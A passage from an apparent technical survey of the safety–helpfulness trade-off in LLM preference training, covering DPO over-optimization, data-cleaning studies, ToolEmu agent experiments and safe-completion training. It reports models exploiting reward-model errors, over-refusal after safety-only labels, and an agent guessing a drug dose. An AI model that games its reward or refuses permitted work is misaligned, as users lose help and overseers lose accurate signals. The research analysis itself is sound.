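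DPO can also over-optimize the reward implied by its own network. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to DPO and two related methods, and found that quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The decline often began before the model had finished one pass through the training data, so even a short DPO run can over-optimize.

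Over-optimization can make a frontier appear to move outward when it has moved inward. Suppose a short run scores 80 for safety and 70 for helpfulness with the training reward models, and 78 and 68 with better judges. A run four times as long scores 88 and 80 with the training reward models, but 74 and 66 with the better judges. The longer run dominates the shorter one on the training rewards but is worse on both safety and helpfulness according to the better judges.

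Longer training can also lead to the opposite mistake, where the path of checkpoints looks like a conflict between safety and helpfulness but the lost helpfulness comes from a faulty reward model. If the helpfulness reward model is easier to exploit than the safety one, true safety may keep improving while true helpfulness starts to fall. A more accurate helpfulness reward, with the same safety weight, would reduce the drop in helpfulness.

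A comparison between compute budgets needs two sets of trusted judges, one to select a stopping point for each run and the other to score the selected models. If the larger budget's frontier lies outside the smaller one's on the second set's scores, the extra compute has produced better responses. If it lies outside only on the training rewards, the most likely explanation is that the longer search exploited more of the reward model's mistakes.

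## Experiments that clean or filter the data

Some of a reward model's mistakes come from the comparisons it was trained on. If those comparisons contain errors, correcting or removing them may reduce the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Researchers have tried this in several ways, and the scores often changed a great deal. However, besides removing errors, most filters change how often safety or helpfulness decides a label, how many pairs remain and which requests those pairs cover. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that bad labels were limiting the model.

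### What counts as a dirty pair

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, audited 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o-mini mark every response as safe or unsafe, and kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. The filter kept only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%).

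The full breakdown follows from the published percentages:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The label contradicts the judge only in the last row. By their own count, Kumar and colleagues found inverted safety labels in about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, although they call the dataset's safety labels "effectively inverted". Most of the discarded pairs could have accurate labels. An annotator answers the question correctly by picking the less harmful of two harmful responses, or the more helpful of two safe ones. These pairs are bad data only for a developer who wants every comparison to include one safe and one unsafe response.

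A statistical definition of noise gives very different results from the safety filter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF but only 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas the safety filter discarded 84% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF figure may be too high. The analysis covered 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs, so it probably treated each response as a separate item. A good response that lost to a better one could then be flagged as mislabeled.

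The judge also makes mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had human annotators check 100 model responses that the judge had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe. The annotators found 13 of the first group to be unsafe and only one of the second to be safe. If the error rate is similar on the training data, roughly one in eight chosen responses in the cleaned dataset is still unsafe. The same judge scored the trained models, so the evaluation could miss the same kinds of errors.

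### The same filter under DPO and PPO

Xu and colleagues tested two filters on SafeRLHF with both DPO and PPO. They combined the dataset's helpfulness and safety labels by preferring the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They then removed pairs with two unsafe responses, and in a further run also removed pairs with two safe responses.

| Optimizer and data | Helpfulness | Harm (lower is better) | Safe responses |
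|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO, without both-unsafe pairs | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO, without both-unsafe or both-safe pairs | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| PPO, all pairs | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO, without both-unsafe pairs | 5.88 | −9.12 | 92.6% |
| PPO, without both-unsafe or both-safe pairs | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |

Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe made the DPO model more helpful and less harmful, so this model dominates the one trained on all pairs. The same filter made the PPO model more helpful but more harmful.

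The difference may come from how the two optimizers use pairs in which both responses are unsafe. DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, even though the preferred response is unsafe. PPO's reward model only learns which response is less harmful, which helps it distinguish degrees of harm. Removing these pairs could therefore help DPO but deprive PPO of useful information.

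The filter also increases the share of comparisons decided by helpfulness, much as a lower safety weight would, so the PPO model may simply have moved along its frontier. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model became better at recognising fine differences in helpfulness. Sweeping the safety weight on each dataset could distinguish these explanations.

Once both kinds of pair are gone, no label depends on helpfulness. PPO's helpfulness score fell to −8.04, and Xu and colleagues report that the model often declined to answer. The toy example with the rare partial answer shows why. If the labels depend only on safety, the refusal and the partial answer get the same reward, so the refusal remains 19 times as likely as the partial answer, just as in the reference model. A model that never gave the harmful answer would therefore refuse 95% of the time. A better optimizer wouldn't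 help, because the labels don't rank the partial answer above the refusal.

Filtering can reverse the ranking of the optimizers. PPO dominates DPO on all pairs and after the both-unsafe pairs are removed, but DPO dominates PPO when the both-safe pairs are removed too, leaving only mixed pairs. Whether this second removal made PPO safer depends on the safety score. PPO's average harm worsened from −9.12 to −4.51, but its share of safe responses rose from 92.6% to 94.9%.

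Each of the six rows is a single point, with no sweep or matching on KL divergence. The PPO run on all pairs also started from a model trained on Alpaca instructions, while the DPO run on all pairs started from a version with extra training on safe SafeRLHF responses. From that second model, PPO scored 4.47 for helpfulness and −12.33 for harm. The paper doesn't specify the starting model for the filtered PPO runs. If they also started from the second model, removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised helpfulness by 1.41 points rather than 4.19 and worsened the harm score by 3.21.

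The extra training on safe responses gave more consistent results than the filters. It improved both scores for both optimizers. DPO's helpfulness score went from −4.19 to −1.62, and its harm score from −0.97 to −3.50. The extra training changes the reference model rather than the preference labels, but the results show that part of DPO's original trade-off was avoidable.

### Thirteen cleaning methods

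*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, using the same training procedure throughout. Each method identifies doubtful pairs and removes them or flips their labels. Some methods use GPT-4o or reward models, and others use rules of thumb, such as keeping the most complex prompts. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each version of the data and scored its responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

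Compared with the uncleaned data, cleaning raised the average reward in 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset and lowered it in 30. Removal helped in 19 of 32 cases, but flipping helped in only three of 20.

The most reliable method asked six public reward models to vote. If more than half preferred the rejected response, the pair was suspect. The table shows the average reward after each treatment of the suspect pairs:

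| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Flipping a pair's label helps only if the annotator chose the wrong response. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping doesn't fix those pairs, or pairs in which both responses are harmful. If the voters were wrong, it turns a correct label into an error.

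Yeh and Li also tested removing suspect pairs with seven other algorithms that, like DPO, train on fixed data. Across all eight algorithms, removing these pairs raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset, so the benefit is unlikely to be specific to DPO. The benchmark did not include on-policy methods such as PPO.

The results don't show whether a safety–helpfulness frontier moved, because each metric combines several qualities into one score. GPT-4o, for example, rated harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail together. The benchmark's other metric, the win-tie rate, is easy to misread because it counts ties as successes. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of the prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 65%. This may be why many methods have win-tie rates above 60% even though their average reward fell.

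Part of the apparent gain could also come from using reward models for both cleaning and scoring. A committee of reward models removes the human judgements that conflict with its own. Another reward model that scores responses similarly will then tend to favour a model trained on the remaining data, whether or not the removed judgements were mistakes. Yeh and Li found that GPT-4o agreed well with human judges on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, which is reassuring but covers only one dataset.

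The benchmark has no control that removes the same number of pairs at random. Two of the methods kept 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, and raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72 and 6.77. With one pass through the data and 64 pairs per update, the smaller dataset cut DPO training from about 2,500 steps to fewer than 100. DPO can over-optimize before it finishes one pass, so the shorter run might have helped even if the selection was useless. Cleaning the data also changed the reference model, because most runs first trained it to imitate the chosen responses in the cleaned dataset.

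On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six reward models voted against cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing a larger set that included those pairs raised it to 8.48. This result is hard to explain by noise. Two other reward models ranked the results in the same order, so the scorer is probably not responsible. Without repeated runs, however, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from training variation.

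The best amount of data to remove is also uncertain. Yeh and Li suggest 20–30%, based on two methods that let the user set how much to remove. But removing 10% gave the highest average reward in four of the eight combinations of method and dataset, and removing 40% did in one.

### Small removals and deliberate errors

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) included a random control in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. To find doubtful pairs, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked 32 safety-related features and scored each pair by how much more strongly its chosen response activated the safe features than the unsafe ones.

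A low score suggests that the chosen response isn't clearly safer. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs gave the best safety accuracy of the five rates tested, which ranged from 2% to 10%. Accuracy here is the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model prefers the better response. The researchers also flipped labels on purpose, either at random or in the highest-scoring pairs.

| Change to the training data | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
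|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove the lowest-scoring 4% | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Flip 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Flip the highest-scoring 0.5% | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Flip the highest-scoring 5% | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Targeted removal improved both safety and chat compared with the original data. Compared with random removal, it improved safety by one or two points but was slightly worse on chat, so the chat gain over the original data is not evidence that targeting helps chat. The differences are small, and some results at 8% and 10% differ by up to about a point between the paper's tables. Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model on the rewards, so the effect on an assistant's frontier is unknown.

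The deliberate errors had much larger effects. Flipping about 500 selected labels lowered the smaller reward model's safety accuracy by nine points. Flipping ten times as many at random did not lower it, although chat accuracy fell by about five points. The overall error rate in a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the damage to safety unless one also knows where the errors are.

A short calculation shows why random errors do less harm. Suppose people prefer one response with probability p, and a fraction ε of the labels then flips at random. The response now wins with probability

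ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If annotators prefer the better response with probability p above 50%, and labels are flipped at random with probability ε below 50%, the better response is still preferred with probability above 50%. With ε = 0.2, a reward difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.57 but keeps its sign, so a reward model with enough data will still rank the two responses correctly. Errors concentrated in one kind of pair, however, can make the worse response the one labeled as preferred more than 50% of the time, and so reverse what the reward model learns about that kind of request.

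Random label errors shrink the differences in reward, so they act much like a larger KL penalty. Cleaning the labels restores those differences, and the model then drifts further from the reference model at the same τ. Experimenters should therefore compare the frontiers from clean and noisy datasets at equal KL divergence.

A gentler alternative keeps every pair but trusts some labels less. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, estimated the confidence in each label from the model's internal activations. They used a version of DPO that minimizes

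(1 − ε) · loss on the label + ε · loss on the reversed label.

The intention is to give doubtful pairs a larger ε. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the model's implied preference for the chosen response is 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, that is a reward difference of 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO with one-sided labels would keep pushing the difference up. Adjusting ε changes the objective but not the number of pairs.

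On Llama-2-7B, the method reduced the average rate of toxic responses from 25.7% with ordinary DPO to 21.4%. It also replaced the original pairs with new responses from the model, labelled by the same reward signal. Ordinary DPO on newly built pairs reached 22.8%, so confidence weighting probably accounts for only about 1.4 points of the 4.3-point gain. Deng and colleagues focused on toxicity in these comparisons, so the effect on helpfulness remains unclear.

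### Easy and hard pairs

A filter can also remove difficult examples that the model needs. Kumar and colleagues kept both easy and hard pairs but changed their order. Before training, they had the model answer each prompt and measured whether its answer was more similar to the safe or the unsafe response in the pair. A pair is easy if the model's answer resembles the safe response.

Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. About half the pairs are available a quarter of the way through. After each stage, the trained model becomes the new reference model. The experiments started from three models whose safety guardrails had been removed, and used three seeds per method. Each arrow points from ordinary DPO to Staged-Competence:

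| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Successful attacks (%) | MMLU (%) | HellaSwag (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2 → 13.9 | 33.6 → 22.7 | 59.9 → 57.9 | 59.7 → 56.5 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1 → 13.3 | 48.0 → 31.2 | 71.0 → 70.1 | 79.1 → 80.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10.3 → 2.6 | 30.8 → 8.8 | 62.9 → 59.9 | 70.1 → 70.3 | 1.6 → 1.1 |

Averaged over the three models, harmful responses fell from 23.5% to 9.9% and successful attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 3.2 points on Llama and rose slightly on the other two models. Over-refusal was already close to zero under ordinary DPO, so it could not have fallen much further.

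Every arm used the cleaned data, so the gains come from the training schedule rather than from cleaning. Measuring the filter's contribution would require an arm trained on the original 92,840 pairs. Staged-Competence may also have drifted further than ordinary DPO, because the KL penalty restarts from a safer reference model after each stage. Extra drift could explain the lower MMLU scores and some of the safety gain. Most of the safety gain didn't depend on updating the reference model, since a version that introduced hard pairs gradually but kept the original reference model still cut harmful responses by 9.7 points, compared with 13.6 for the full method.

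The same paper shows that the amount of data can matter even when all of it is clean. Kumar and colleagues randomly removed pairs from each difficulty level and trained again with Staged-Competence. On Llama, the rate of harmful responses barely changed, from 11.4% with all the data to 12.3% with half. On Qwen, it rose from 4.0% with all the data to 16.1% with three quarters and 46.0% with half, which is worse than ordinary DPO on the full set. These are single runs, and Qwen averaged 13.3% across three seeds with all the data, so the exact figures are unreliable. However, the rate with half the data is still far above that average.

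A filter that removes even a modest number of pairs from a category of harm with few examples could also weaken safety while making the average label more accurate. Some categories, including malware and fraud, each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. Ordinary DPO gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories and 16.5% of those in other categories.

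Kumar and colleagues also built a dataset of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, by matching safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts. After ordinary DPO on this larger set, 72.2% of Llama's responses were harmful, compared with 22.2% for the smaller cleaned set. They suspect that the BeaverTails labels are noisier. Narrow coverage may also be part of the reason, because the larger set had only 4,617 distinct prompts, about ten pairs for each.

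Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on only one helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF. PPO kept 38% of the gain in gold reward it achieved with the full dataset, and DPO kept 14%. The subset is smaller as well as narrower, so the result combines the effects of less data and less coverage.

### Controls for a filtering experiment

Experimenters can find out why a filter works by building a series of datasets that introduce its effects one at a time. All the datasets except the original should be the same size.

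| Training data | What a change from the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Original data | — |
| Random subset, as large as the cleaned set | Effect of having less data |
| Subset with the cleaned set's mix of pair types, harm categories and difficulty | Effect of a different objective and coverage |
| Cleaned set | Effect of removing label errors |
| Cleaned set with errors put back | Whether those errors reproduce the old trade-off |

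Every row needs the usual sweep from a common reference model and the same number of training steps. With five weights and three seeds, this takes 75 runs per optimizer. If randomly shrinking the dataset already moves the frontier outward, the old model was probably overtrained. If the frontier moves only between the matched subset and the cleaned set, label errors are the likely cause.

This design would expose the main problem with the audit's filter, which keeps only pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. A random subset of 10,931 pairs would contain only about 1,290 of these. To match the cleaned set's mix of pair types, experimenters would have to select the same pairs that the filter kept. No comparison can therefore change only the label errors, so any gain from the filter has to be attributed to a change in objective, coverage or data size.

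Relabelling is a better way to isolate the effect of label errors. Several new annotators could answer the original question about each pair without seeing the old label, and experimenters would change the label only where the annotators clearly disagreed with it. The prompts, responses and number of pairs would stay the same. Adding pairs that record new dimensions of preference is a different remedy, because it deliberately changes the preferences the model is trained on.

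The injected errors should resemble the real ones. Random flips are a useful baseline, but Shi and colleagues' results suggest that they would greatly understate the damage from errors concentrated in safety-critical pairs. Experimenters could instead put back the original labels that the new annotators corrected, starting with a quarter of them and then adding the rest. If those errors caused the trade-off, the frontier should move steadily inward as they are put back.

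The final test should include ambiguous requests and score them separately. Yeh and Li found that their reward models' votes were often split when two responses were of similar quality, which made the majority filter more likely to remove the pair. For the car-thief question, a pair might compare a safe overview with one that reveals slightly too much. Discarding such pairs could raise the average score but leave the model without the examples it needs to give a safe, useful answer.

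## Experiments in which the frontier did not move

In most of the experiments so far, some change to training improved both safety and helpfulness scores for at least one model. Two studies from 2026 report a trade-off that persisted, one across dozens of training configurations and the other despite a fourfold increase in sampling.

### Agents on a declining line

Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* tests agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. One language model simulates each tool's output, and another scores the finished attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one, the user wants to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and entered it in the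 records, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

ToolEmu's original helpfulness score measured, in effect, whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the scoring instructions so that the helpfulness and safety scores would overlap as little as possible.

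The training data came from 3,888 attempts, with 27 models each attempting every task. Plaut paired attempts at the same task and kept a pair if one attempt beat the other by at least two points on safety, on helpfulness or on the average of the two. Plaut then used DPO to train four source models on these pairs: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Each went through five schedules, with the KL penalty τ set to 0.05 or 0.1. In the two-stage schedules, the model from the first stage became the reference model for the second.

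All runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, was 16 or 64. The tasks were split randomly into 72 for training and 72 for testing, once for each of three seeds. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, labelled the data separately, and each scored only the models trained on the other's labels. This makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one judge's quirks.

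The table averages the published rank-16 scores over the four source models and both judges. Each pair gives helpfulness first and safety second.

| Training | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (source models) | 2.22 / 1.35 | 2.22 / 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 / 1.48 | 2.21 / 1.46 |
| Safety only | 1.48 / 2.39 | 1.69 / 2.18 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 / 2.24 | 1.83 / 2.05 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 / 2.13 | 1.70 / 2.12 |
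| Both at once | 1.67 / 2.13 | 1.71 / 1.97 |

The source models were helpful but unsafe, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Safety training made them much safer and less helpful, and later helpfulness training reversed only a little of this change. At τ = 0.1, the safety-only models were 0.72 points safer than the helpfulness-only ones, and 0.59 points of that difference remained after the second stage. Across all models and penalties, Plaut found that 84% of the difference persisted.

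Plaut then plotted how far each configuration had moved from its source model on the two scores. The 40 points lie near a single downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). At rank 64, R² was 0.75. Training on both scores at once only produced more points near the same line.

In the attempts used for training, by contrast, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.01. Some of the 27 models did well on both. Averaged across the two judges, GPT-5 scored 2.58 for helpfulness and 2.45 for safety, so it dominates every row of the table.

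### Why the line is not a frontier

An earlier version of the paper called this pattern a linear Pareto frontier. The August 2026 version calls it a negative correlation, which is a weaker and more accurate claim. A fitted line runs through the middle of the points, while a frontier runs along their outer edge and leaves out every dominated model. Phi 4 trained on both scores at τ = 0.1 reached 1.76 for helpfulness and 2.23 for safety. Safety training alone at the same penalty reached 2.03 and 2.38. Both points are near the line, but only the second could be on a frontier. Five of the eight joint runs are dominated by another configuration of the same model.

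A correlation is also weak evidence of what better training could achieve. Five of the 40 configurations beat their source model on both scores, though never by more than 0.16 points.

The two halves of the experiment, which used different judges, differed more than the averages show. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, Phi 4 trained on helpfulness and then safety at τ = 0.1 rose from 2.20 to 2.30 in helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 in safety. Qwen 2.5 7B trained on both scores at τ = 0.05 rose from 1.84 to 1.92 in helpfulness and from 1.06 to 1.46 in safety. The helpfulness gains are small enough to be noise, but safety improved with no visible loss of helpfulness. With Qwen 3 32B as the judge, Phi 4 trained on the same schedule lost 0.86 points of helpfulness and gained 0.88 points of safety.

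The judge and the training labels changed together, so we can't tell from the published scores which of them caused the improvements. A third judge could score all the models. If the improvements remained, we could conclude that the labels from Qwen 3 32B moved the frontier outward for two of the four source models.

### Why training may have missed the better strategy

GPT-5's scores are well past the line, which is strong evidence that the tasks don't cause most of the trade-off. The four source models therefore stayed near the line mostly because of capacity, optimization or data.

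One interpretation, which Plaut offers in the earlier version, is that each source model has a fixed level of capability that post-training only redirects. How a model was trained appears to matter a great deal, and size alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. By GPT-5 mini's scores, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen 3 family, with reasoning on, raised helpfulness from 2.39 to about 2.6 but left safety near 1.3. GPT-4.1 was almost as helpful as GPT-5 (2.56 against 2.66) but scored much lower on safety (1.34 against 2.28).

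Plaut also cautions that full-rank DPO or reinforcement learning could behave differently, and that methods designed for several objectives may outperform plain DPO. The experiments used a single small benchmark and kept the learning rate and most other settings at standard values. A shortage of suitable data may also have kept the frontier from moving. Each single score and judge had between 10,000 and 13,400 pairs, but the two scores together had only 2,093 and 3,580. Plaut attributes the shortage to the fact that few of the 27 models were both safe and helpful, and compensated by making three passes through the joint data instead of one.

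The rule for selecting pairs suggests a more specific cause. A gap of two points in the average means a gap of four in the sum of the scores. Since the sum can't exceed 6, a rejected attempt can have a sum of at most 2. The metformin guess scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, a sum of 4, so it could never be the rejected attempt in a joint pair. Judging by the source models' average scores, most of their other attempts couldn't be either. The models learned from the joint data to avoid attempts that were bad overall, but the data left out the most useful comparison, between a helpful attempt that is safe and an equally helpful one that isn't.

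The results fit this explanation. Joint training was meant to raise the average of the two scores, but it reached only 1.90 at τ = 0.05 and 1.84 at τ = 0.1, while safety training alone reached about 1.93 at both penalties. A simple follow-up would be to keep every pair in which the better attempt is at least as good on both scores and at least two points better on one. This would add the missing comparisons and probably enlarge the dataset.

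The R² of 0.01 is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it appears. It pools weak models that did badly on both scores with strong ones that did well on both, which can hide a trade-off within each model. It may also mix easy tasks with hard ones, whereas DPO compares only attempts at the same task. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would show whether the safety pairs had taught the models to be unhelpful.

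*RUBAS* (2026) reports a better outcome from online reinforcement learning for agents. Its reward scores tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness separately. Safety improved on several benchmarks and base models while the agents remained useful, and removing either the detailed reward or the online training made the results worse. Because the objective differs from Plaut's, these results don't prove that DPO was the problem, but on-policy RL is the obvious next optimizer to try on ToolEmu.

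### More sampling and a supposed ceiling

The second study is *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, by ShiYing Huang, Liang Lin and colleagues. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The prompts came from SafeRLHF for safety and HelpSteer2 for helpfulness. They scored the responses with a reward model and, for each prompt, paired the highest-scoring safe response with the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or with the lowest-scoring safe one if none was unsafe. They then ran DPO on the pairs from the two datasets, either one dataset after the other or both together.

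| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO on safety data | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO on helpfulness data | 30.0 | 68.3 |
| One after the other, 16 responses | 99.8 | 39.6 |
| One after the other, 32 responses | 97.9 | 34.4 |
| One after the other, 64 responses | 97.5 | 46.4 |
| Together, 16 responses | 99.5 | 54.4 |
| Together, 32 responses | 99.6 | 53.0 |
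| Together, 64 responses | 99.4 | 54.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompts themselves limit how high the two scores can go. But the table shows a plateau only between 16 and 64 responses, and the frontier had already moved a long way before that. At a win rate of 54.4%, random routing between the two single-purpose models would be harmless about 56% of the time, whereas joint training on 16 responses reached 99.5%.

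The experiment also used the extra compute only to sample more responses from which to choose training pairs. It didn't sample more at test time, train for longer or use a larger model. If reward scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 responses is on average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the best of 16. The paper reports no repeated seeds or sweep over the weight on safety, and the uneven results for training on one dataset after the other suggest considerable noise.

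As further evidence for a ceiling, Huang and colleagues report that over 30% of responses to the safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, however many they sampled. If this share is calculated over all the responses, it should stay constant, because they all come from the same model. More sampling can improve only the best response to each prompt. The judge was also told to ignore harm when rating helpfulness, so a refusal of a harmful request would by definition score near the bottom.

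### Whether the new data changed the objective

To get past the ceiling, Huang and colleagues created prompts that combine a harmful request with a harmless one. In one, the user wants to get someone's legally parked car towed and also asks about the distortions discussed in cognitive behavioural therapy. The ideal response refuses the first request and answers the second. A language model wrote four versions of each combined prompt, and the model being trained responded eight times to each version. Huang and colleagues kept the version with the largest gap in reward between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and used those two responses as a DPO pair.

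In the main experiments, 5,856 of these pairs replaced the pure safety data. With UltraFeedback as the helpfulness data, training on all the data together gave a harmless rate of 96.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 79.1%. The closest baseline, which also picks the sampled pair with the largest reward gap but uses ordinary prompts, reached 94.0% and 70.1%. The new data improved both scores, but these figures can't be compared with the 53–54% plateau, which came from HelpSteer2.

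The objective changed too, because the new pairs reward refusing one part of a request while answering the rest, a preference that purely harmful prompts can't capture. The prompts and the source of the responses also differ from most baselines. The researchers used Llama Guard both to separate safe from unsafe responses when building the data and to measure the final harmless rate, so part of the safety gain could come from the model learning what Llama Guard classifies as safe.

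A good control would use the same harmful and harmless requests as separate prompts, with the same number of pairs and method of choosing responses. If training on these did equally well, combining the requests would be unnecessary. A second control could keep the combined prompts but label the pairs for safety alone. If that also did well, the new prompts would matter more than the new preferences.

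A ceiling on these tests could not demonstrate a genuine conflict between safety and helpfulness, because the two are scored on different responses. The harmless rate comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and the win rate from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary ones. A model that refused the first set and answered the second well would score highly on both. Any trade-off is an artifact of training on one kind of request affecting responses to the other.

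The order of training also had very different effects in the two studies. When Huang and colleagues used ordinary DPO, safety training gave a harmless rate of 90.4%, but helpfulness training afterwards reduced it to 56.5%. Helpfulness training alone gave 38.5%. By Plaut's measure, about 35% of the safety difference persisted, compared with 84% in ToolEmu. The trade-off may therefore be much easier to change through training in some settings than in others.

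### What a persuasive null result needs

Before a frontier is treated as a limit, several strong optimizers should fail to move it, and they should differ enough that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. *BSO* shows Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO all lying along one trade-off curve, which could easily have been mistaken for a limit until a new loss function went beyond it. Even with the new loss, a larger penalty on unsafe responses eventually reduced helpfulness, so some trade-off remained beyond the old curve. For ToolEmu, a convincing set of optimizers would include DPO with the missing comparisons, on-policy RL and best-of-n with a reward for both scores.

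The budget should increase until the results stop improving, and ToolEmu's joint runs hadn't clearly reached that point. Halving τ from 0.1 to 0.05 raised safety by 0.16 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.04, a far better trade-off than the same change produced in the safety-only runs. Lower penalties, longer training and full-rank updates might have continued the trend. Testing larger models would help distinguish a lack of capacity from poor optimization.

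The data should include accurate comparisons between good and slightly better responses, and the test scores should have room to rise. In Lu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, clarity scores quickly approached their maximum, so models on the frontier differed little in clarity and mainly traded accuracy against length. Harmless rates above 99% also leave little room for improvement. ToolEmu scores have more room to rise, but 72 test tasks per seed may be too few to detect a modest improvement.

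Most importantly, experimenters should search directly for responses that do well on both scores. Plaut already has 27 attempts at every task. For each safety weight, one judge could pick the best attempt at each task and the other could score it, so that lucky scores aren't rewarded. Averaging over the tasks would give a frontier known to be achievable, and its distance from the trained models' frontier would be a minimum estimate of the artifact.

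The source models could then be trained to imitate the selected attempts on the training tasks. If they then did well on new tasks, the obstacle was DPO or its data. If they couldn't reproduce the strategy even on the training tasks, limited capacity would be the more likely obstacle. If the search found no good attempt at a task, even from stronger models or human experts, safety and helpfulness probably do conflict on that task. The metformin request may contain a small genuine conflict, because an agent that has to ask for the dose can't finish the task in the same turn.

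## Production models, where the objective changed as well

Developers often announce that a new model is both safer and more helpful than the one it replaces. If the tests are the same, this proves that better scores on both were possible, but it seldom shows why the old model scored lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking model, for example, differs from its predecessor o3 in architecture, training data and general ability. OpenAI also changed what its safety training rewards, so the two models might behave differently even if everything else had stayed the same.

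### From refusing or complying to safe completions

OpenAI trained o3 to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the blunter one, although the information was equally dangerous.

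Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the response instead of the request. In its first stage, a reasoning model answers each request with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, and a judge discards the unsafe answers. The new model learns to imitate the rest without seeing the policy. It learns to answer in full, give high-level guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning maximizes

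r = h · s.

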